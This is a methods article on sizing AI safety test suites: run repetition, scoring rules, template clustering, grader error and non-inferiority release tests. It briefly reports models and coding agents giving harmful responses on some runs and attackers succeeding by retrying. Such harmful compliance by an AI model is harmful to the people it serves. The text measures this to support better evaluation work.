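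Those figures describe the score of one model. Wang measures the difference between two models on the same questions, which cancels out the difficulty that both models share. The noise between runs doesn't cancel, because each model's runs are independent of the other's, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining noise. Wang finds that it usually exceeds the noise between cases. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the researcher neither pairs the results nor averages over runs. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

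Both findings can hold for the same data. If two models have the median ICC from the LeetCode study and their success rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.9, repeats can reduce the variance of each model's score by a factor of at most 1.34, but they can reduce the variance of the difference by a factor of up to about 4.4. Wang's statistical model from the previous section implies an ICC of 0.5 for a single score, so repeats can at most halve that score's variance. But it also gives both models identical success rates on every question, so the difference has no variance between cases, and enough repeats can bring its variance as close to zero as needed.

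Other choices widen the gap. Wang's finding is clearest at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, where responses vary more than at 0.3. The LeetCode problems were mostly either easy or impossible for a given model, so repeats had little variation to average out. Wang also excludes pairs of models with very different scores, and similar models tend to fail on more of the same cases. The effect was largest for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, where the standard error from the choice of cases was about a sixth of the standard error from repeated runs of each case.

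A release decision usually compares two similar versions, so Wang's result is more relevant, but neither study covers safety tests. If an update replaces consistent failures with new ones, the variance between cases stays large even after pairing, and repeated runs help little.

### How many runs to pay for

The best number of runs depends on the price of a case. Suppose a case costs *c*case to write and review, and a graded run costs *c*run. With a fixed budget, the team can afford *n* = budget / (*c*case + *R* × *c*run) cases. Putting this into the formula for the variance of a single score and minimizing it gives the rule that Zhou and colleagues use:

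*R* = √[ ( *V*within / *V*between ) × ( *c*case / *c*run ) ].

If new cases are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one run per case and as many cases as possible. For the LeetCode data, a second run starts to become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little. If problems cost ten times more, 16 runs would be optimal, but stopping at five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they cost a tenth as much, using five runs instead of the optimal number would widen it by 9%.

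For a paired comparison, *ω*² replaces the variance between cases, the average of *σ*A² and *σ*B² replaces the variance within them, and each version gets *R* runs. Suppose a case costs $20 and a graded run costs 20 cents. For versions A and B with fragile cases, the total cost would be:

| Runs of each case, per version | Cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,719 | about $35,100 |
| 5 | 464 | about $10,200 |
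| 10 | 307 | about $7,400 |
| 23 (the optimum) | 218 | about $6,400 |
| 50 | 181 | about $7,200 |

Five runs per case achieve most of the saving. Going from ten runs to 23 saves another $1,000 but leaves only about 11 fragile cases in the suite, which isn't worth it if the team is unsure of its assumptions about those cases. For long agent tasks, a run can cost dollars rather than cents, which makes the best number of runs much smaller.

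All of these calculations need estimates of the two variances, which a team can't get from one run per case. Zhou and colleagues consider this the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per case. To estimate *V*within, the team multiplies each case's observed pass rate by its observed failure rate and by *R* / (*R* − 1), then averages the results over all cases. To estimate *V*between, the team subtracts *V*within / *R* from the variance of the observed pass rates across cases.

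The subtraction is easy to forget, and it matters most for paired differences. Two equally safe versions will have slightly different averages on many cases by chance, which looks like variance between cases. In Wang's test on 500 maths problems with five answers each, leaving out the subtraction caused a typical error of about 70% in the paired variance between cases, and resampling more problems didn't reduce the error. In an appendix, Miller estimates *ω*² directly from the case averages, which works only with many runs. For versions A and B with five runs, this method would give an *ω*² of 0.0059 instead of 0.0019, and the team would plan for 778 cases instead of 464.

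A team should also keep the verdict on every run of each case, not just the total score for each pass through the suite. Those verdicts give a far more accurate estimate of the noise between runs than the spread of a few total scores does. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

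### Temperature zero is no remedy

At a temperature of zero, a model picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at every step, which reduces the noise between runs without repeating each case. *The Instability of Safety* finds that a single run of Llama at temperature zero matches the majority of five such runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. But unless the product also runs at temperature zero, the test measures a different system from the one people use.

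Suppose versions A and B refuse the fragile cases on 80% and 60% of runs. If a single token decides whether the model refuses, both versions would refuse every time at temperature zero and score 100%. The test would not detect the regression, but users would still receive twice as many harmful responses from B as from A.

Lowering the temperature can also turn noise between runs into noise between cases, which repeats can't reduce. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly on a true/false test is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At temperature zero, each question becomes either always right or always wrong, and the variance between cases triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Noise between runs was lower at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.8, but noise between cases was higher, so the total was about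 the same.

Temperature can also change the average score. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero, with the same agent software. That 11-point shift is far larger than the differences most comparisons are designed to detect.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, because small rounding differences in parallel computation can change which token scores highest. Repeated runs of the agents at temperature zero differed by up to several points. Among the small safety models, 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels across five runs at temperature zero, although some changes came from the grader. One of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave identical text in all five runs on only 17.6% of prompts.

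For multiple-choice tests, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the score, which removes the noise between runs without changing the temperature. Most safety cases need a full response to be judged, so the practical choice is to average over runs at the temperature users get.

### What counts as a failed case

A team that runs each case several times has to combine the results. Their average estimates the share of responses that are harmful. Other ways of combining them measure something else, though a team may call any of these numbers a failure rate.

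A *majority vote* fails a case if more than half of its runs fail. *Any-failure scoring* fails it if at least one run does. On a safety suite, *all-pass scoring* is the same rule stated the other way round, since a case passes only if every run passes. For a case that fails a share *f* of runs, the chance of at least one failure in *R* runs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*R*. With five runs, the rules give these failure rates:

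| Pattern | Average | Majority vote | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stubborn failures | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A, random failures | 1% | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| A, fragile cases | 1% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| B, fragile cases | 2% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

A majority vote is a bad choice for most safety tests because it hides failures that happen on a minority of runs. If random failures doubled from 1% to 2% of runs, the majority-vote failure rate would rise only from 0.001% to 0.008%, which no realistic suite would detect. *The Instability of Safety* claims that a single run misjudges 7.5% of prompts, and this figure has the same problem. If a model refuses a request on four runs out of five, the majority verdict is "safe", so the fifth run counts as an error even though the model did produce a harmful response.

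Any-failure scoring suits a threat model in which an attacker can try again. In the same study's tests of the small open models, 454 combinations of model and prompt produced at least one compliant response in 20 runs. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two. But any-failure rates rise with the number of runs, so a rate based on four runs isn't comparable with one based on ten.

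*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 212 tasks that test whether coding agents cause harm. It runs each task four times and counts the task as compromised if any run is harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code software caused harm on 20.9% of tasks. Across all the tasks counted, the share of harmful runs could be anywhere from 5.2%, if each compromised task had one harmful run, to 20.9%, if all four were harmful. The benchmark also applies all-pass scoring to a harmless twin of each task, and includes a task in the safety score only if the agent completes the twin on all four runs. This keeps an agent from appearing safe because it is incompetent, but it also excludes tasks that the agent can do only some of the time.

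On capability tests, the rule for combining repeated runs can change a score greatly. With its own training software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the repair tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% on all five.

Turning several runs into one verdict also discards information. With fragile cases and five runs per version, detecting the regression from A to B takes 464 cases if the team compares averages, 782 if it uses majority votes and 884 if it uses any-failure scoring. A team that cares about attackers who retry may accept the extra cases that any-failure scoring needs, since the average doesn't measure those attackers' chance of success. The team should choose the scoring rule and the number of runs in advance, along with the significance test.

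## What do related cases and grading errors do to the number?

The sample sizes so far assume that cases in the suite are independent and that the grader is always right. If a team writes ten cases from each template, the required 2,316 cases per version can rise to about 4,400. If the cases are independent but the grader misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the requirement can rise from 2,316 to about 6,500.

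### Cases that come in families

Writing new safety cases is slow, so test writers often fill in a template many times, or paraphrase and translate prompts they already have. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of safety evaluations, gives the example of HarmfulQA, a prompt set in which 20 prompts ask how to use cultural studies for various harmful ends. A model version that fails one of these is more likely to fail the others, so the 20 prompts carry less information than 20 unrelated ones.

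The design effect, used above for repeated runs, also applies to groups of cases. With *m* cases per template, it is 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where ICC, the intraclass correlation, now measures how alike the outcomes are within a template. In an example from Kaur, ten cases per template with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% then takes about 4,400 cases per version. At a 99% pass rate, a correlation of 0.1 means that when one case fails, each of the other nine in its template has about an 11% chance of failing, compared with 1% for a case picked at random.

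The *effective sample size* is the number of cases divided by the design effect. For 1,000 cases from 100 templates, it is 526. If the team doubles the set to 2,000 cases by adding ten paraphrases to every template, the effective sample size rises to 690. If the team instead writes 100 new templates with ten cases each, the effective sample size rises to 1,053.

| Cases per template | Design effect | Cases per version | Templates |
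|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,316 | 2,316 |
| 5 | 1.4 | about 3,240 | 650 |
| 10 | 1.9 | about 4,400 | 440 |
| 25 | 3.4 | about 7,870 | 315 |
| 100 | 10.9 | about 25,200 | 252 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the team needs at least 232 templates, no matter how many paraphrases it adds. Paraphrases can still show whether a refusal depends on the exact wording.

A team can use the formula for repeated runs to estimate the correlation from past releases. Here *q* is the average share of a template's other cases that also fail when one case fails.

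### Clustered standard errors

After the test, the team can account for the correlation with a *clustered standard error*, which doesn't require an estimate of the ICC. To compute it, the team subtracts the overall pass rate from each case's score and adds up the results within each template. It then squares these totals, sums them, takes the square root and divides by the number of cases. The standard error is larger when failures are concentrated in a few templates than when they are scattered, because those templates have large totals and squaring increases their weight in the sum.

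Suppose a version fails ten of 1,000 cases, with ten cases per template. The usual standard error is 0.31 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 0.30 points if the failures fall in ten different templates, 0.70 if they are split evenly between two, and 1.0 if they all come from one. With all ten failures in one template, the suite in effect has 100 cases, one of which failed.

Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the unclustered one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which asks only three or four. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The required number of cases grows with the square of these ratios, so clustering multiplies it by about 9.3 on DROP,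 1.2 on RACE-H and 3.5 on MGSM.

The MGSM ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. If a safety suite included every prompt in seven languages and had the same correlation, versions A and B would need about 6,200 cases each, or about 890 distinct prompts. This is only a rough guide, because the models solved only about three-quarters of the MGSM problems, and refusals may be more or less consistent across languages than maths answers are.

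To compare two versions on the same cases, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences between their scores. Pairing cancels the difficulty both versions share, but it doesn't cancel a regression concentrated in a few templates. McNemar's test is also unreliable here, because it treats discordant pairs as independent coin tosses, and six new failures from one template are much closer to one piece of evidence than to six. A simple alternative is to apply the coin-toss calculation to the number of templates on which the new version did worse and the number on which it did better.

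Kotawala repeated the analysis of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, grouping the questions by their 14 subjects. The number of gaps too small for the test to detect rose from four of nine to six. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that gives a design effect of 1.88. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions could detect. The gap came mostly from particular subjects, so the adjusted requirement was 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

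That adjustment suits a claim about questions from new subjects. If the claim covers only these 14 subjects, they aren't a sample from a larger set, and differences between them add no noise. The number of unresolved gaps also depends on how Kotawala groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half gives five, and grouping questions by difficulty gives nine. A safety team usually wants to know about a fixed list of policy areas, so it should cluster by template rather than by area.

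### Clean results from related cases

Related cases make a version more likely to pass every case by luck. A version that fails 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 if the cases are independent. If the 300 cases come from 30 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same template, the chance rises to about 12%.

Kaur advises against correcting for this by putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, because that interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size usually isn't one. The number of failures would also need scaling, which would turn one failure in 1,000 cases into 0.53 failures in 526. More fundamentally, the design effect describes how much the score varies, not the chance of seeing no failures.

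Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact interval alongside one from a model that includes the correlation, such as the *beta-binomial*. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 1,000 clean cases from 100 templates with a correlation of 0.1, the 95% upper bounds on the failure rate are:

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Exact, ignoring templates | 0.30% |
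| Beta-binomial | 0.43% |
| Exact, with effective sample size | 0.57% |

Here the shortcut is too pessimistic. Kaur also allows generalized estimating equations, a regression method for correlated data, but this method doesn't work when no case fails, because there is no variation to estimate. Clustered standard errors also fail then, because they come out as zero.

### A grader that makes mistakes

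A grader can accept a harmful response or flag a safe one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of true passes that it accepts. (Many papers on AI graders count a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.)

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and version A gives harmful responses to ten of 1,000 cases. The grader catches nine of them. It also flags 2% of the 990 safe responses, or about 20. The observed failure rate is therefore 2.88%, and more than two-thirds of the reported failures are false. In general, for a true failure rate *f*,

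observed rate = sensitivity × *f* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *f*).

For version B, with a true failure rate of 2%, the observed rate is 3.76%. The one-point difference between versions shrinks to 0.88 points, because grading errors multiply every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1. The false flags also add noise to both scores. With the observed rates, the two-proportion formula gives about 6,500 cases per version, 2.8 times as many as with a perfect grader.

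| Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2,316 |
| 90% | 100% | about 2,580 |
| 70% | 100% | about 3,330 |
| 90% | 99.5% | about 3,540 |
| 100% | 98% | about 5,470 |
| 90% | 98% | about 6,500 |
| 90% | 95% | about 12,800 |

A grader's specificity affects the number of cases needed far more than its sensitivity does, because nearly all responses are safe and any of them can be falsely flagged. A grader that misses 30% of harmful responses requires fewer cases than one that catches 90% but flags one safe response in 200. Conservative grading, which Anthropic used for its harmful-request test, can therefore increase the number of cases needed for a comparison if it lowers specificity.

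False flags also remove most of the benefit of running both versions on the same cases. If B fails everything that A fails, the comparison needs 778 cases with a perfect grader. With a grader that has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it needs about 4,960, because grading errors now cause most of the discordant pairs. This assumes that the grader errs independently on the two versions' responses. If it tends to wrongly flag both responses to the same prompt, some of the errors cancel.

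Grading errors also distort any-failure scoring, which fails a case if any of its runs is flagged. With five runs per case and a 2% chance of a false flag on each run, 9.6% of completely safe cases count as failures. Beyer and colleagues raise the same concern about attacks that make many attempts, since the grader can err on each one.

One recommendation is to check flagged responses by hand, which takes little work when the pass rate is near 100%. If reviewers remove every false flag, comparing versions A and B takes about 2,580 cases per version instead of 6,500, and the reviewers read about 170 flagged responses in total. They shouldn't know which version wrote a response. Reviewers also make mistakes.

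Template effects and grading errors can combine. With ten cases per template, a correlation of 0.1 and the same imperfect grader, the team needs about 8,600 cases per version if false flags are unrelated to the template, and about 12,400 if they cluster as strongly as real failures.

### Correcting the score for known errors

A team that knows the grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

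*f* = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For version A this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1%. The correction goes back to a 1978 article by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out its large-sample behaviour, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in terms of failure rates, as we do here.

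The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost power. It divides both the difference between two versions and its standard error by 0.88, so the test still takes 6,500 cases. On 1,000 cases, version A's corrected failure rate has a standard error of 0.60 points, about twice the 0.31 points with a perfect grader, and the corrected rate is below zero about one time in 30. Worse graders amplify the noise further. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) finds the correction fragile when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is about 0.44, because small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

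The team also has to estimate the grader's error rates, usually by having people label a sample of responses. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) splits the variance of the corrected rate into one part from the automated verdicts and two from the human labels. Written for failure rates, the standard error is

√( *o* (1 − *o*) / *n* + (1 − *f*)² × *Sp* (1 − *Sp*) / *n*safe + *f*² × *Se* (1 − *Se*) / *n*harmful ) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

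Here *o* is the observed failure rate on *n* cases, *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, and *n*harmful and *n*safe are the numbers of human-labelled harmful and safe responses. Adding automated verdicts shrinks only the first term.

Suppose people label 500 safe responses and 50 harmful ones. The standard error for version A is then 0.93 points on 1,000 cases. With unlimited cases it would still be 0.71 points, almost all of it from uncertainty about specificity. Reducing the 0.71 points to 0.31, the sampling error of 1,000 perfectly graded cases, would require about 2,500 labeled safe responses. Reducing it to 0.1 points would require about 25,000.

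Confirming that a grader rarely flags safe responses takes as many cases as confirming that a model rarely fails. If the grader flags none of 299 safe responses, the bound for clean results shows only that its specificity is above 99%, and a specificity of 99% would still roughly double version A's apparent failure rate. Showing that specificity is above 99.9% takes 2,995 safe responses with no false flags.

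Most of the labelling effort should go to safe responses. At a 1% failure rate, the best ratio under the formula is about 46 safe responses to each harmful one. Even so, a normal run produces few harmful responses, so a team may have to add some from older or weaker models. In principle, the correction still works when the labelled set has a different mix from the test set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the share of positive cases in the labelled set from 30% to 70% while the test set stayed at 51%, and the average bias stayed below 0.7 points. But the added responses must be as hard to grade as the new version's, and blatant failures from an old model are probably easier.

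A team comparing two versions can test for a change without knowing the grader's specificity if the grader has the same error rates for both, because the false flags then cancel on average. The team needs to correct for grading errors only to state the size of the change or either version's true failure rate.

### A grader that treats the versions differently

Grader error rates that differ between versions are much more dangerous. Suppose both versions truly fail 1% of cases, but the new one explains its refusals at greater length, and the grader mistakes some of the detail for help. The grader's specificity is 98% for the old version and 97% for the new one. The observed failure rates are 2.88% and 3.87%, which looks like a one-point regression. With 6,500 cases per version, the team would get a false alarm about 88% of the time. With ten times as many cases, it would get one almost every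 time. Unequal error rates could just as easily hide a real regression.

Beyer and colleagues found a published example of this problem. In 2024, Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT test. According to the automated grader, o1 handled about 87.5% of the prompts safely and Claude 78.9%, a difference with a p-value of 0.004. (Beyer and colleagues read these scores off a chart.) Human graders gave 92% and 90%, with a p-value of 0.38. The automated scores were therefore 4.5 points too low for o1 and 11.1 too low for Claude, and this error accounted for most of the apparent gap. The models may still differ in safety, since the 95% interval for the human-graded difference runs from about 2.5 points in Claude's favour to 6.5 in o1's.

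The same team compared two widely used automated graders on almost 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The gap between the graders' attack success rates varied by up to 24 points between models, even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. So a shared origin doesn't guarantee that a grader will treat two versions of a model alike. The team had no human labels, so they couldn't tell which grader was wrong.

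They suggest checking at least about 100 responses by hand for every new model, attack or defence. A sample that size would catch a bias like the one against Claude, but it is too small for a one-point comparison, because the false-flag rate could still be 3% even if reviewers find no false flags among 100 safe responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human labels to correct both models' scores when the grader's quality differs between them. Using separate labels for each model avoids this problem, but only if the labelled responses resemble those in the test.

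### How consistent are automated safety graders?

Some grading errors are random, meaning the same grader can give different verdicts on the same response. A team can reduce these errors by grading each response three times and taking the majority verdict. If the errors behind the example's 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity were entirely random, this would raise those rates to 97.2% and 99.9%, and the number of cases needed would fall from 6,500 to about 2,580. Repeated grading doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistakes every time.

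Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured rerun noise and sensitivity to the wording of the grading policy. They gave models a written safety policy and up to 500 records of AI agents at work, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. Each model graded every record three times at temperature zero with the original policy, and then with reworded policies. Three human annotators checked that the rewording hadn't changed the meaning. The table shows how often two identical runs disagreed, and how many more verdicts changed with the reworded policies.

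| Grader | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none (−0.8%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% (not significant) |

Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. The abstract gives this as the maximum, but restructuring the policy's sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini's. Ambiguous records made up half of the sample from one source, compared with a natural share of about 10%, but they aren't the main explanation. On clear records alone, the extra changes were still 2.7% to 6.5% for the four smaller models.

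These figures are large compared with a one-point change in a pass rate. When the pass rate is near 50%, changes from "safe" to "unsafe" can be partly offset by changes in the other direction. When it is near 100%, almost every verdict is "safe", so nearly all the changes are to "unsafe", and a rewording that flips 1% of safe verdicts lowers the pass rate by about a point. A team that edits its grading policy or updates its grader between releases should therefore regrade the old version's stored responses, so that both versions are graded the same way.

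Weng and colleagues also calculate how many cases are needed to detect this instability. If identical runs disagree on 5% of verdicts, detecting a 5-percentage-point increase in changed verdicts takes 185 cases, and detecting a 3-point increase takes 477. The same formula gives about 3,900 cases for a 1-point increase. It treats the rerun disagreement rate as known, although the researchers estimate it from the same records. They call the formula conservative because records with noisy verdicts also tend to get different verdicts after rewording, but it is conservative only if that link is fairly strong.

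By this calculation, the smallest effect that GPT-5.6 Sol's 200 graded records could reliably reveal is about five points, or somewhat less after pooling the three kinds of rewording. Finding no extra changes is encouraging for larger graders, but it doesn't rule out an effect big enough to hide a one-point regression or look like one.

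## How many cases does a release decision need to show that a new version is no worse?

Before a release, a team usually wants to rule out a regression, and failing to find one doesn't do that. Suppose versions A and B both truly pass 99% of cases. To show that B is less than one point worse than A, the team needs about 1,225 cases per version, or about 620 if both versions run on the same cases and disagree on 1% of them. To rule out a drop of half a point, it needs 4,897 cases per version.

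### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

As the first section explained, a team that releases version B unless a test finds a significant fall in the pass rate is more likely to make a bad release when its suite is small. With a non-inferiority test, the team releases B only if the test shows that the pass rate has not fallen by more than a set margin. The table compares the two approaches for a one-point margin, with both tests at the 5% level and using the normal approximation.

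| Cases per version | Releases a 98% version unless it finds a significant fall | Releases a 98% version after a non-inferiority test | Releases a 99% version after a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83% | 5% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 5% | 73% |
| 2,316 | 20% | 5% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 5% | over 99.9% |

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a rule that blocks a release only when harm is detected and compared it with a non-inferiority test. Both used 512 test examples per category and a tolerance of two points. The harmful model scored 2.2 points lower than the current version in one category and eight points higher in all the others. With 32 categories, the first rule released this model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. The gap is so wide partly because the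 drop barely exceeded the tolerance, which made the harm very hard to detect.

Medical researchers have often made the same mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a methods paper on comparing hospitals, cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23% of the 88 studies used an appropriate test with a margin fixed in advance.

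### The hypotheses and the decision rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the standard method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), its guidance for drug companies. With pass rates in place of drug effects and *M* for the margin, the two hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis, assumed until the data contradict it: *p*A − *p*B ≥ *M*, so B is worse by at least the margin.
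- Alternative hypothesis: *p*A − *p*B < *M*, so B is either better or worse by less than the margin.

The team calculates a confidence interval for the fall in the pass rate and releases B only if the upper limit is below *M*. Suppose *M* is one point, each version runs on 1,225 separate cases, and A fails 12. If B fails 15, the observed fall is 0.24 points and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.94 points, so the team releases B. If B fails 17, the limit is 1.13 points and the team keeps A, even though a difference test would give a p-value of about 0.35, which is not statistically significant.

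The significance level is now the chance of releasing a version that is worse by exactly the margin, and power is the chance of releasing one that is as safe as the old version. At 80% power, the team withholds one in five equally safe versions.

The calculations here use a one-sided 5% level, which corresponds to the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes this as the method recommended by CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials. Drug regulators are usually stricter. The FDA typically uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of a false pass. The European Medicines Agency does the same in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). At the 2.5% level, versions A and B would need about 1,555 cases each.

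A version can pass a non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) lists this among the five possible outcomes of such a trial. Suppose the old version, A, fails 200 of 20,000 cases and the new version, B, fails 300. The 95% interval for the fall in pass rate runs from 0.28 to 0.72 points, so B is significantly worse but still passes a test with a one-point margin. The team should report the whole interval, because just calling B "non-inferior" would hide a 50% increase in failures.

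Using the interval also avoids some arbitrary verdicts. Kotawala compares two models that scored 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with 10,042 questions. The ordinary version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so a rule that blocks falls significant at the 5% level would block this one under the ordinary version but not under the exact one. The interval's upper limit for the gap is about 0.84 points, which is within a one-point margin.

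### Deriving the number

To pass, the observed fall must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. For 80% power, that threshold must be 0.84 standard errors above the true fall, *δ*. The distance from the true fall to the margin is therefore 2.49 standard errors, which gives

*n* = 6.18 × [ *p*A (1 − *p*A) + *p*B (1 − *p*B) ] / (*M* − *δ*)²

cases per version. If both versions pass 99%, *δ* is zero and the square brackets contain 0.0198. A one-point margin then requires 6.18 × 0.0198 / 0.0001, or 1,225 cases.

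The assumption that B is exactly as safe as A has a large effect on this number:

| True pass rate of version B | Cases per version, one-point margin |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 409 |
| 99% | 1,225 |
| 98.75% | 2,445 |
| 98.5% | 6,103 |

A team that expects a slight loss and considers it acceptable has to account for that loss when choosing the number of cases. With only 1,225 cases per version, it would release a version with a true pass rate of 98.5% about 30% of the time.

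If both versions run on the same cases and are equally safe, the variance of the difference is the discordance, *d*, and the formula becomes *n* = 6.18 × *d* / *M*². At 1% discordance, where B fails half of the cases that A fails, the formula gives 619 cases. If the versions' failures are unrelated, it gives 1,225 again.

The 619 cases give about 80% power, but the normal approximation understates the risk of a bad release because the expected counts are small, with only three new failures and three fixed ones. If B fails everything that A fails and another 1% of cases, the team would expect six new failures. It would release B if it saw three or fewer, which happens about 13% of the time instead of 5%. A team that plans a suite of this size should simulate both a safe version and a version at the margin, and lower the number of new failures it accepts until bad releases are rare enough.

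Perfect scores are even more misleading, because B would then pass with any margin under the normal approximation. If both versions pass all 50 of their cases, the Agresti-Caffo interval puts the one-sided upper limit on B's drop in pass rate at 4.4 points. By that method, each version needs about 230 cases before two perfect scores support a one-point margin.

The choice of method can also make a test require more cases than necessary. Zhang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality in one of their tests. It gives a valid limit for any scores within a known range, but it doesn't account for how rarely the two versions disagree. For a one-point margin with 80% power, their formula requires about 180,000 shared cases.

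### Testing against a fixed threshold

A team can instead require each version to pass more than a fixed share of cases, whatever the old version scored. Let *p*₀ be the threshold and *p*₁ the true pass rate. The number of cases is

*n* = [ 1.645 √( *p*₀ (1 − *p*₀) ) + 0.84 √( *p*₁ (1 − *p*₁) ) ]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

Showing that a version's pass rate is above 98% takes about 990 cases if the true rate is 99%. An exact binomial test needs a similar number. With 970 cases and up to 12 failures allowed, a version with a true pass rate of 98% has a 4.9% chance of passing the test, and one at 99% has an 82% chance. If no failures are allowed, 149 cases are enough to support the same claim, but a version at 99% has only a 22% chance of passing.

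Testing against a threshold requires running only one version, so it takes less than half of the 2,450 runs needed to compare two versions on separate cases. But the number of cases needed rises quickly as the threshold approaches the true pass rate. Showing that a version with a true pass rate of 99% exceeds a 98.5% threshold takes about 3,220 cases.

A fixed threshold also depends on the grader's accuracy. The grader in the previous section caught 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones. It would give version A an observed pass rate of 97.1%, so A would usually fail a 98% threshold. In a comparison, false flags cancel out if the grader treats both versions alike. A threshold is more useful when the team has a reason for the absolute number, such as a limit on how many harmful responses a service may produce. It can't show that safety was preserved, because a pass rate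 that falls from 99.8% to 98.5% is still above 98%.

### Who decides how much worse is acceptable?

Regulators use two limits to set the margin for a drug trial. The margin can't exceed the whole benefit of the old drug over no treatment, because a new drug could otherwise pass without working at all. Within that limit, the margin should be the largest loss that doctors would accept. One trial described by the FDA compared reteplase, a treatment for heart attacks, with the older drug streptokinase. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of those 2.1 points, so the trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points over streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

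Requiring a new version to preserve half of the old version's benefit would be a poor rule for a safety suite. If a model without safety training passed 40% of cases, version A's benefit would be 59 points, and a new version that lost 29 of them would still count as no worse. In its draft, EMA warns that a large loss isn't acceptable just because the old treatment has a large effect. A safety team should instead start from the number of additional harmful responses it can accept.

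Critics are partly right that margins are arbitrary. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* notes that patients and clinicians may disagree widely about which differences matter. The FDA also acknowledges that researchers often choose margins that preserve only half of a drug's benefit, partly because a smaller margin would make the trial too large. The EMA says that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, researchers should admit this instead of picking a margin they can achieve.

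A difference test also requires a judgement about how large a fall matters. A team that runs 2,316 cases per version has decided that a one-point fall matters and has accepted a one-in-five chance of missing it. A non-inferiority margin makes this choice explicit if the team sets it before the test. If the team also publishes the confidence interval, readers who prefer a smaller margin can apply it.

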